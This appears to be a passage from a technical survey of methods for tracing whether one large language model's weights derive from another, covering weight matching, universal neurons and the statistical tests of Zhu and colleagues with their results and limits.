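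Li and Shen extended merging to large pretrained models. They kept the permutations that weight matching finds, then used gradient descent to adjust rotations and other function-preserving changes in both models until the models interpolated between them had a low loss. Language models with 160 million parameters had almost no loss barrier on Wikipedia text, and models with billions of parameters had small barriers. A large image transformer's ImageNet accuracy stayed above 69% along the entire path.

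These methods have much more freedom than a permutation to lower the barrier, so a low barrier obtained with them is weaker evidence of where the models came from.

### What weight matching aligns

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that the weights of two networks that merge without loss are not nearly the same after matching. They trained pairs of networks from different random weights and measured the distance between each pair's weights before and after matching. The last column of the table gives the loss barrier halfway between the matched networks. A negative value means the merged network had a lower loss than the originals.

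| Network and data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.17 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.18 |
| MLP, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.03 |

For an exact shuffled copy, the reduction would be 100%. If two weight vectors have the same length and are unrelated before matching, matching them to a cosine similarity of c multiplies their distance by √(1 − c). Under these assumptions, the reductions in the table correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.13 for the two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.33 and 0.36 for the MLPs. Llemma kept a higher similarity to Llama 2-7B, 0.51, even after heavy retraining.

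Even after matching, the networks are too far apart for closeness to explain why they can be merged. Ito and colleagues estimated the barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss around each VGG11 network and got about 3.0, but the actual barrier was 0.04.

Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Part i responds to inputs along the direction vᵢ, multiplies them by the singular value sᵢ and produces an output along uᵢ. If P and P′ reorder the rows and columns of the second network's matrix, weight matching maximizes the sum over all layers and all pairs of parts of

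sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · P uⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P′ vⱼᴮ).

The largest singular values therefore affect the score the most. If both matrices have singular values of 10 and 1, aligning their leading components can add 100 to the score, while aligning their minor components can add only 1.

Ito and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds and found nearly the same singular values in their hidden layers. The networks differed mainly in their singular vectors, which matching can bring closer together. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the alignment of these vectors was close to zero before matching. Afterward, the leading vectors were better aligned than the full set, but they still reached only about 0.2 in VGG11 and ResNet20. This partial alignment is enough for merging because the inputs to a hidden layer lie mostly along its leading singular vectors. Activation matching gave similar results.

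An exact copy matches the original in the minor directions as well as the leading ones. The minor directions have little effect on the output, so training does little to make independent networks match in them. A comparison restricted to the leading directions therefore leaves out some of the best evidence for copying.

A low barrier does not require this partial alignment. Ito and colleagues also searched directly for permutations that minimize the merged network's loss. For VGG11, the barrier fell to 0.06, but the distance between the weights stayed at about 800 and the alignment of the leading directions was only 0.04. The networks merged well even though the permutation did not pair units with similar weights. When they matched two networks to a third in this way, the barrier between those two was 2.17, compared with 0.14 for weight matching.

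### Units that recur across training runs

Merging depends on whole layers, but an auditor may be more impressed by individual pairs of units that respond to exactly the same things. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) traces the search for such pairs to *Convergent Learning*, which matched units between image classifiers. The standard reference for language models is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). It compared GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens.

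For each unit, the study took the highest correlation with any unit in another model and subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's units. The mixtures contain the same information as the units, so the difference, called the excess correlation, measures how much better individual units match than arbitrary directions do. The study averaged this difference over four other models and called a unit universal if the result was above 0.5.

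*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used a similar score on five GPT-2 Small models, with 5 million tokens and several thresholds.

| Source | Model | Excess correlation above | Universal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | 0.5 | 1.23% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 0.5 | 1.26% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 0.5 | 4.16% |
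| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 0.4 | 11.33% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 0.5 | 5.71% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 0.6 | 2.41% |

Nandan and colleagues' figures come from step 300,000, about three quarters of the way through training. The share of units above 0.5 was already 4.74% at step 100,000, so most of these units appear early. The threshold matters more than the difference between the two papers, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines where to set it.

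These percentages are small, but GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 MLP units, so about 1,200 of them have close counterparts in models trained from other seeds. An auditor who looked only at the clearest pairs would find many convincing matches between models that share no weights. Most units in a lightly retrained copy should have close counterparts, so the whole distribution of scores is more informative than the best matches.

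Dravid and colleagues found that units also recur across models with different training data or architectures. They matched units between Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models of similar sizes, up to about 30 billion parameters. The models split text differently, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers share. The number of recurring units grew as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the total therefore yields 41% to 62% more recurring units, while the share of units that recur falls by 19% to 29%.

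Dravid and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which features compete for units. The most useful features get their own units, which look alike in any network that learns those features. Less useful features share units in combinations that differ between networks. If the usefulness of the r-th feature falls as r^(−β), the number of features with their own units grows as N^(1/β) in a network of N units. The measured powers correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Their model fits the counts, but they have not derived it from how networks train.

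Recurring units can be very specific. When Dravid and colleagues matched Pythia-6.9B with OPT, they found a unit in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. They used it to identify JavaScript functions in a collection of code in several languages, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 out of 1. In larger models, the recurring units respond more often to code and mathematics. Finding the same specialized unit in two models is therefore weak evidence that one was copied from the other.

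### Large values and shared vocabularies

A single very large activation can make two unrelated units look alike. Suppose every text in the probe data has 1,000 tokens and starts with the same marker. If two units both have activations of 100 on the marker and unrelated random activations with a standard deviation of 1 on the other 999 tokens, their correlation is 0.91. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the correlation to about zero.

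Gurnee and colleagues observed 105 such units, which respond to the start of a text, and most of the largest-weight units they examined were of this kind. Universal units in general tend to have large weights and to activate rarely but strongly. The same few tokens still dominate the correlation even if each unit's activations are scaled to a common length.

A shared vocabulary also produces matches. The most common universal units in Gurnee and colleagues' study respond to a particular word or part of a word, and most are in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 English letters, they found a universal unit that responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Two models are more likely to both develop such units if they split text into the same tokens.

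Token frequencies could also affect weight matching through the embedding table. Suppose that in each of two unrelated models, how common a token is accounts for 20% of the variation in one embedding coordinate. Across 32,000 shared tokens, the two coordinates then have a correlation of about 0.2, which is 36 standard deviations above zero if the tokens are treated as independent. In a test against random numbers, this would be overwhelming evidence of a relation, and the relation is real, but it comes from the language rather than from copying.

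An auditor can reduce this risk as AWM does, by scoring the match on weights that played no part in finding it.

### Why activations are more misleading than weights

Two language models that read the same text have to solve much the same problem, so their activations can agree even if their weights do not. Suppose a unit in model A has incoming weights w and reads the stream vector h. Model B represents the same information in a rotated stream, Rh, and has a unit with incoming weights Rw. Both units have the same activation on every input, since

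(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h.

If a neuron in one model has input weights w and receives input x, and a neuron in another has weights Rw and receives Rx, where R is a rotation, then their activations have a correlation of 1 because the rotation preserves the dot product. But when R is a random rotation of 4,096 coordinates, the cosine similarity between w and Rw is typically about 1/64 in size. Each model's coordinates come from its random initial weights, so comparing activations instead of weights discards evidence of where the model started.

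Independently trained image classifiers are easier to match by their weights than transformers are. The first layer of every classifier reads the same pixels, so weight matching has a common starting point even for independent ResNets. Independent transformers become easier to match when an auditor fits a rotation between the two models' residual streams, as Theus and colleagues and Li and Shen do for merging.

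*FNF* shows how badly a score based on activations can fail. The paper compares REEF's CKA score with a new score. To compute the new score, it divides the coordinates of each model's activations into 64 groups whose members tend to be active together, compares every group in one model with every group in the other, and reports the highest correlation.

| Models | Relation | CKA | *FNF* score |
|---|---|---|---|
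| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3-8B | Unrelated | 0.907 | 0.322 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | Unrelated | 0.857 | 0.256 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | Same family | 0.748 | 0.580 |
| Llama 2-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B | Trained separately, same architecture | 0.416 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2-7B and Amber | Trained separately, same architecture | 0.367 | 0.302 |
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | SOLAR built from Mistral's layers | 0.323 | 0.574 |

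An unrelated pair has the highest CKA value in the table, and the only pair in which one model certainly contains the other's weights has the lowest, so no threshold could separate the related pairs from the unrelated ones. The paper does not establish why the unrelated pairs score so high. One possible cause is a few very large activations, since CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most.

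The *FNF* score does better here, but it also has weaknesses. Taking the highest of 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations raises the score of every pair, related or not. The gap between related and unrelated pairs is also fairly narrow. Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.377 with the unrelated Llama 3-8B and 0.465 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which *FNF* counts as a relative. Models of different sizes from one developer usually have similar training data but need not share any weights, so learning from the same text can raise their score even if neither model started from the other.

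## Testing whether a match shows common origin

Unrelated models can also match, so an auditor needs to know how often a match as good as the observed one would occur without a common origin. Zhu and colleagues presented two tests for this at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. Only the initial weights count as random, so two models trained on the same data from different random weights are independent. Likewise, a model trained from random weights to imitate another model's outputs is independent of that model.

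### The exact test

The exact test disregards how similar the matched units are and looks only at their positions in the two weight files.

Standard training code draws every hidden unit's initial weights from the same distribution, and standard optimizers treat all positions alike, so all n! orders of a layer's units are equally likely both before and after training. If the suspect model is unrelated to the original, it carries no information about the original's order, and matching the two returns a uniformly random permutation.

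This is true even if the two models have learned similar features. If both have a neuron that responds to JavaScript, the solver may pair those neurons, but one could be number 212 in its file and the other number 9,040. Neurons that recur across independent models therefore can't cause false positives in this test.

In a copy that nobody has shuffled, unit i usually matches unit i. The test measures this with Spearman's rank correlation between each unit's position i and its partner's position π(i):

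r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (n(n² − 1)).

If every unit matches its own position, r is 1. For random permutations, r averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). With 11,008 units, that is 0.0095, so an r of 0.05 is more than five standard deviations above zero. The p-value is the probability that a random permutation would give an r at least this high. For layers this wide, a standard formula based on the t-distribution gives the p-value almost exactly. Zhu and colleagues run the test separately on the up-projection weights and the MLP activations.

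A slower version of the test works with any similarity score. It shuffles the original model's units many times and counts how many shuffled versions match the suspect at least as well as the unshuffled original does. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. Earlier work found that the raw distance between weights is unreliable, because some related models are farther apart than unrelated ones. Comparing each pair with its own shuffled versions solved this problem, probably because it puts all pairs on the same scale.

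The guarantee requires assumptions about only one of the two models, so a developer who knows how their own model was trained can test anyone else's model against it without trusting the other developer. The test remains valid with dropout, which switches off random units during training, although the proof needs a slight extension.

### Combining layers

A language model has dozens of MLPs, and the units of each can be reordered independently of the others. For independent models, the layers' p-values are therefore independent, and Fisher's method can combine them. If a p-value p is uniform between 0 and 1, then −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum over L layers follows one with 2L degrees of freedom.

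Weak results from several layers can together give moderate evidence of common origin. For example, Fisher's method combines p-values of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.15 from three layers into the statistic −2 Σ ln p = 13.45. A chi-squared variable with 6 degrees of freedom exceeds this value with probability 0.036.

A single layer can also dominate the result. If one layer of 32 has a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the rest look unrelated, the combined p-value is still about 10⁻²². A tiny combined p-value therefore shows only that at least one layer matches, so an auditor should also look at the individual layers.

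### Why shuffling defeats the exact test

If a copier shuffles the units at random, the solver may recover the permutation perfectly. But because that permutation is uniformly random, its correlation with the file order has the same distribution as it would for an unrelated model. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2-7B with a disguised copy, the exact test gave p-values of 0.52 for weights and 0.32 for activations, even though the two models compute the same function.

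The test could not use the total similarity of the matched units instead of their positions, because reordering the original does not change that total. Every shuffled version would tie with the unshuffled one.

### Comparing two matchings

The robust test matches the two models' gated units by their gate activations, matches them again by their up activations, and computes the rank correlation between the two matchings. A copier who shuffles the units must move each unit's gate and up weights together, so in a shuffled copy both matchings should recover the permutation the copier applied.

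Suppose a copier has shuffled a layer of six units, and retraining has caused one mistake in the up matching.

| Original unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner by gate activations | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Partner by up activations | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The squared differences between the gate partners and the file order add up to 32, so r = 1 − 6·32/210 = 0.09, which is not significant under the exact test. The gate and up partners differ only for units 1 and 5, by one position each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and r = 0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders agree at least this well, so the probability of agreement this close would be 0.008 if the two matchings were unrelated.

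For models without gated MLPs, such as GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues trained a gated MLP to imitate the first MLP of each model, then compared the imitations. The p-value was 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

### Results on public models

The main experiment covered 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, derived from six base models. They form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 independent. All the related pairs, including those with the heavily retrained Code Llama and Llemma, had combined p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ in both versions of the exact test and in the robust test. For the independent pairs, the p-values from all the tests were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as expected when models are independent.

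The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2-7B. The disguises combined reordering, rotation and rescaling.

| Model | Related | Exact test, weights | Exact test, activations | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna 1.5, disguised | Yes | 0.69 | 0.86 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Nous-Hermes, disguised | Yes | 0.77 | 0.24 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| First Llama-7B | No | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.049 |
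| AmberChat | No | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The same disguises defeated HuRef. Its scores for the disguised copies fell to between 0.03 and 0.16, close to its scores for unrelated models.

Comparing outputs would not have worked either. Code Llama is derived from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differ more from Llama 2's than do those of the first Llama and Amber, which are independent of Llama 2. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, found a similar problem with a similarity score based on the words that models' late hidden states favor. Independently trained models with identical training data scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. After correcting for shared vocabulary, the independently trained models still scored higher, at 0.35 versus 0.33.

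The exact test also works on larger models. It gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Llama 2-70B and Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, and 0.57 for Llama 2-70B and Llama 3.1-70B.

### Two models that differ only in their randomness

Independent models from different companies also differ in their data and training settings, which may make false matches less likely. For a harder test, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data.

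| Training tokens | Exact test, weights | Exact test, activations | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 1 billion | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 10 billion | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 18 billion | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.027 |

They conclude that the robust test remains valid for similar models and that the checkpoints differ little. But the robust test's value falls from each checkpoint to the next. Four independent uniform values would include one of 0.027 or lower about 10% of the time, and would fall in strict order about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence of a problem, especially since successive checkpoints of the same models are not independent. The same decline would also appear if the two models gradually developed the same units. The experiment stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train Llama 2, so it doesn't show whether the decline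 continues.

### How much agreement would cause a false match

The robust test has no guarantee because the exact test's argument does not apply to it. Reordering one model's units changes the gate and up matchings in the same way, so storing the units in random order does not make the matchings disagree. If two independent models both develop a unit for JavaScript, both matchings may pair those units correctly and so agree on that pair.

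Suppose the gate and up matchings agree on K of n units and are otherwise unrelated. Averaged over all file orders, their rank correlation is (K − 1)/(n − 1). Dividing by the standard deviation for random permutations gives a z-score of

z = (K − 1)/√(n − 1).

If the matchings agree on 3% of the 11,008 units in a Llama-7B layer, K is 330 and z is about 3.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.0009. If the same happened in all 32 layers, Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹. A small minority of units could make two independent models appear almost certainly related.

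The published results show that agreement in these models was much lower than 3%. If even 20 units per layer (0.2%) agreed, the typical combined value would fall from 0.5 to below 0.2, and the 141 independent pairs show no such shift. The OLMo value of 0.027 would correspond to about 40 agreeing units per layer if it was not due to chance.

This is surprisingly little agreement, given that studies of GPT-2 models trained from different seeds found that between 1% and 6% of units recur. Part of the explanation may be that two models can learn the same gated unit with opposite signs in its up and down weights, which makes the up matching miss the pair. Matching units to the right group is also not enough to produce much agreement. If both matchings pair units for the start of a text with each other but choose arbitrarily within that group, they agree on only one unit per group on average.

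The rank correlation also helps avoid false positives because a few agreeing units barely affect it. Two random matchings agree on one unit on average, and the probability that they agree on 20 or more is about 10⁻¹⁹. A test that counted agreements would therefore be far better at detecting heavily altered copies, but it would also flag models that share only a few recurring neurons. The near-uniform p-values show that the rank correlation is well behaved on these models, but they don't show that the models' gate and up matchings are unrelated.

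### A disguise that the robust test misses

Zhu and colleagues designed the test assuming that any change that preserves the model's outputs should affect the gate and up matchings alike. Sign flips preserve the outputs but reverse a unit's up activations and not its gate activations, so the solver does not select the correct pair in the up matching.

Flipping the signs of a random half of the units would not hide a copy, because agreement on the other half still gives a z-score of about 52 in a layer of 11,008 units. Flipping every unit would make the up matching useless, and the result would look like that of an unrelated model. The auditor can prevent this by using the absolute value of the cosine similarity for the up activations. But this would also restore the recurring units that opposite signs had hidden, so the auditor would need to repeat the comparison on independent models before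 relying on the new values.

### Layers retrained from scratch

A determined copier might replace whole layers. To simulate this, Zhu and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Vicuna 1.5, one at a time, with a randomly initialized MLP twice as wide. They trained each new MLP for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random Gaussian vectors, then compared it with the corresponding layer of Llama 2-7B.

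The robust value was 10⁻³²³ or lower for 30 of the 32 layers. These values correspond to agreement on roughly a third to two thirds of the original number of units, depending on how the code treats the extra width. The value was 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for the last layer and 10⁻²⁶ for the second-to-last layer, where the new MLP had failed to learn the old one's function (its error was 2.3, compared with at most 0.012 for the other layers).

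A copier can't easily hide the copying by retraining layers, which is useful to an auditor. But the new layers matched despite having independent initial weights, because they had learned to compute the same function on the same inputs. The robust test therefore responds to functional similarity as well as shared initial weights. Independent language models usually don't produce a false match because their layers compute different functions, but no theorem establishes how different those functions must be to prevent one.

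### Tracing layers and units

The robust test can also compare every layer of one model with every layer of another. Meta said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B but did not say which layers it kept. Zhu and colleagues compared all 896 pairs of layers and accepted those with a value below 10⁻⁴, a threshold that would give about 0.1 false matches by chance. Each of the smaller model's 28 layers matched exactly one layer of the larger model, in the same order. Only layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta apparently removed every sixth layer in that range.

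The results for Llama 3.2-1B were less complete, as the test found matches for only 13 of its 16 layers. MDIR, which aligns weights, traced the other three to layers 24, 27 and 30 of the larger model. The test's failure to match two layers is therefore not good evidence that they are unrelated.

Individual units are harder to trace than layers. Activation matching paired units in the first MLP of Llama 3.2-3B with units spread across the whole larger layer, but a random matching would do the same. The evidence comes from agreement between the gate and up matchings, and a p-value of 10⁻⁴ requires them to agree on only about 4% to 5% of the 8,192 remaining units, so a layer can pass the test even if most of its proposed unit pairs are wrong. An auditor who wants to identify the surviving units should keep only the pairs on which both matchings agree.

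The exact test's statistic can also locate shared parts if nobody has reordered them. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model, contains some layers from Mistral-7B. In the first block, the query weights gave a value of 10⁻¹⁸⁹ and the value weights 10⁻¹¹⁴, while the gate and up projections gave 0.52 and 0.72. The values for queries and keys are not guaranteed to be p-values, because training with rotary position encoding doesn't treat all their coordinates alike. Even so, chance does not plausibly explain a value as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁹.

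### Who copied whom

Neither test shows which model came first. Exchanging the two models inverts both matchings, and the inverses agree on the same number of units. Two models with a common ancestor also produce a low value. Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama match because both started from Llama 2, and most of the 69 related pairs are siblings like these. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave reconstructing the family tree to future work.

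Two models can have the same initial weights without any copying. If two developers ran the same code with the same default random seed, their models would start from identical weights, and the tests would correctly classify them as dependent.

Other researchers have tried to recover the direction of descent from the weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) defined the task as reconstructing a tree in which each fine-tuned model has one parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats repeated fine-tuning the same way but assumes that no intermediate model is missing. That assumption is hard to justify in a dispute, where an intermediate model may be private.

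Training records can provide stronger evidence of direction. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models retain recent training text better than earlier text. The developer takes examples from the original's training data, measures the likelihood the suspect assigns to each, and correlates these likelihoods with the examples' order in the original's training. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect is independent of that training run, every order is equally likely, so the correlation gives a valid p-value by the same argument that the exact test applies to hidden units.

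For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. A positive result means that the suspect carries a trace of the original's training run. If the original had started from the suspect, the suspect's likelihoods would be unrelated to the later data order. Shuffling hidden units has no effect because the test uses only the model's outputs. However, the test requires an honest record of the training order, made before the dispute. Otherwise, a developer could sort the examples by the suspect's likelihoods and present the result as the original order.

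The exact test cannot detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another's outputs. The outputs contain no information about the order of the teacher's hidden units, so if the student starts from random weights, the matching is still uniformly random no matter how closely the student imitates the teacher. The robust test is not guaranteed either to detect distillation or to miss it. The experiment with retrained layers suggests that the robust test could detect a student trained to imitate the teacher layer by layer, but it provides little evidence about students that saw only the final text.

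### What a few hundred pairs can show

The exact test's false-positive rate follows from its assumptions, so an auditor who rejects independence when the p-value is below 0.001 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting it for a pair of independent models. The robust test's error rates must be measured experimentally. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most provenance methods, whose thresholds are set empirically and carry no statistical guarantee.

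With a strict threshold, the robust test made no false matches among 141 independent pairs and missed none of the 69 related pairs. If a test makes no errors in N independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/N. Treating the pairs as independent trials gives upper limits of 2.1% for false matches and 4.3% for misses.

Even these limits are too optimistic, because the pairs share models. Six base models can form only 15 different pairings, and fine-tuned versions of the same two bases largely repeat the same comparison. With 15 trials, the upper limit on the false-match rate is 18%. The evidence on misses comes mostly from the Llama 2 family, which accounts for 66 of the 69 related pairs. AWM's perfect separation of 150 pairs is also weaker evidence than it appears, because those pairs share models too.

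The true error rates are probably much lower, since the values for related and independent pairs differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. But a robust value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ does not mean the probability of a false match is 10⁻³⁰⁷. Showing by experiment alone that the false-match rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent pairs, far more than anyone could train.

Larger comparisons exist for other methods. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, using a method that needs only the models' outputs. It detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The false-positive rate is based on fewer than eight false matches, and the same models appear in multiple pairs here too.

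No one appears to have published an independent replication of the tests, although Ahmed's *LLM Model Tracing* provides code for the experiments. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the tests. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites them but leaves them out of its comparison of methods. Its method compares the shape of each weight matrix's spectrum, which reordering can't change, so it doesn't need matching. It produces a similarity score instead of a p-value.

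*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) offers another way to test for shared initial weights. It reports that random initialization already makes a model favor certain output tokens, and that these preferences remain detectable throughout training. A test based on them does not depend on the order of the hidden units, so an auditor could use it to check a low value from the robust test. Continuing the OLMo comparison to the end of training would address the main uncertainty about the robust test more directly, by showing whether its value keeps falling.
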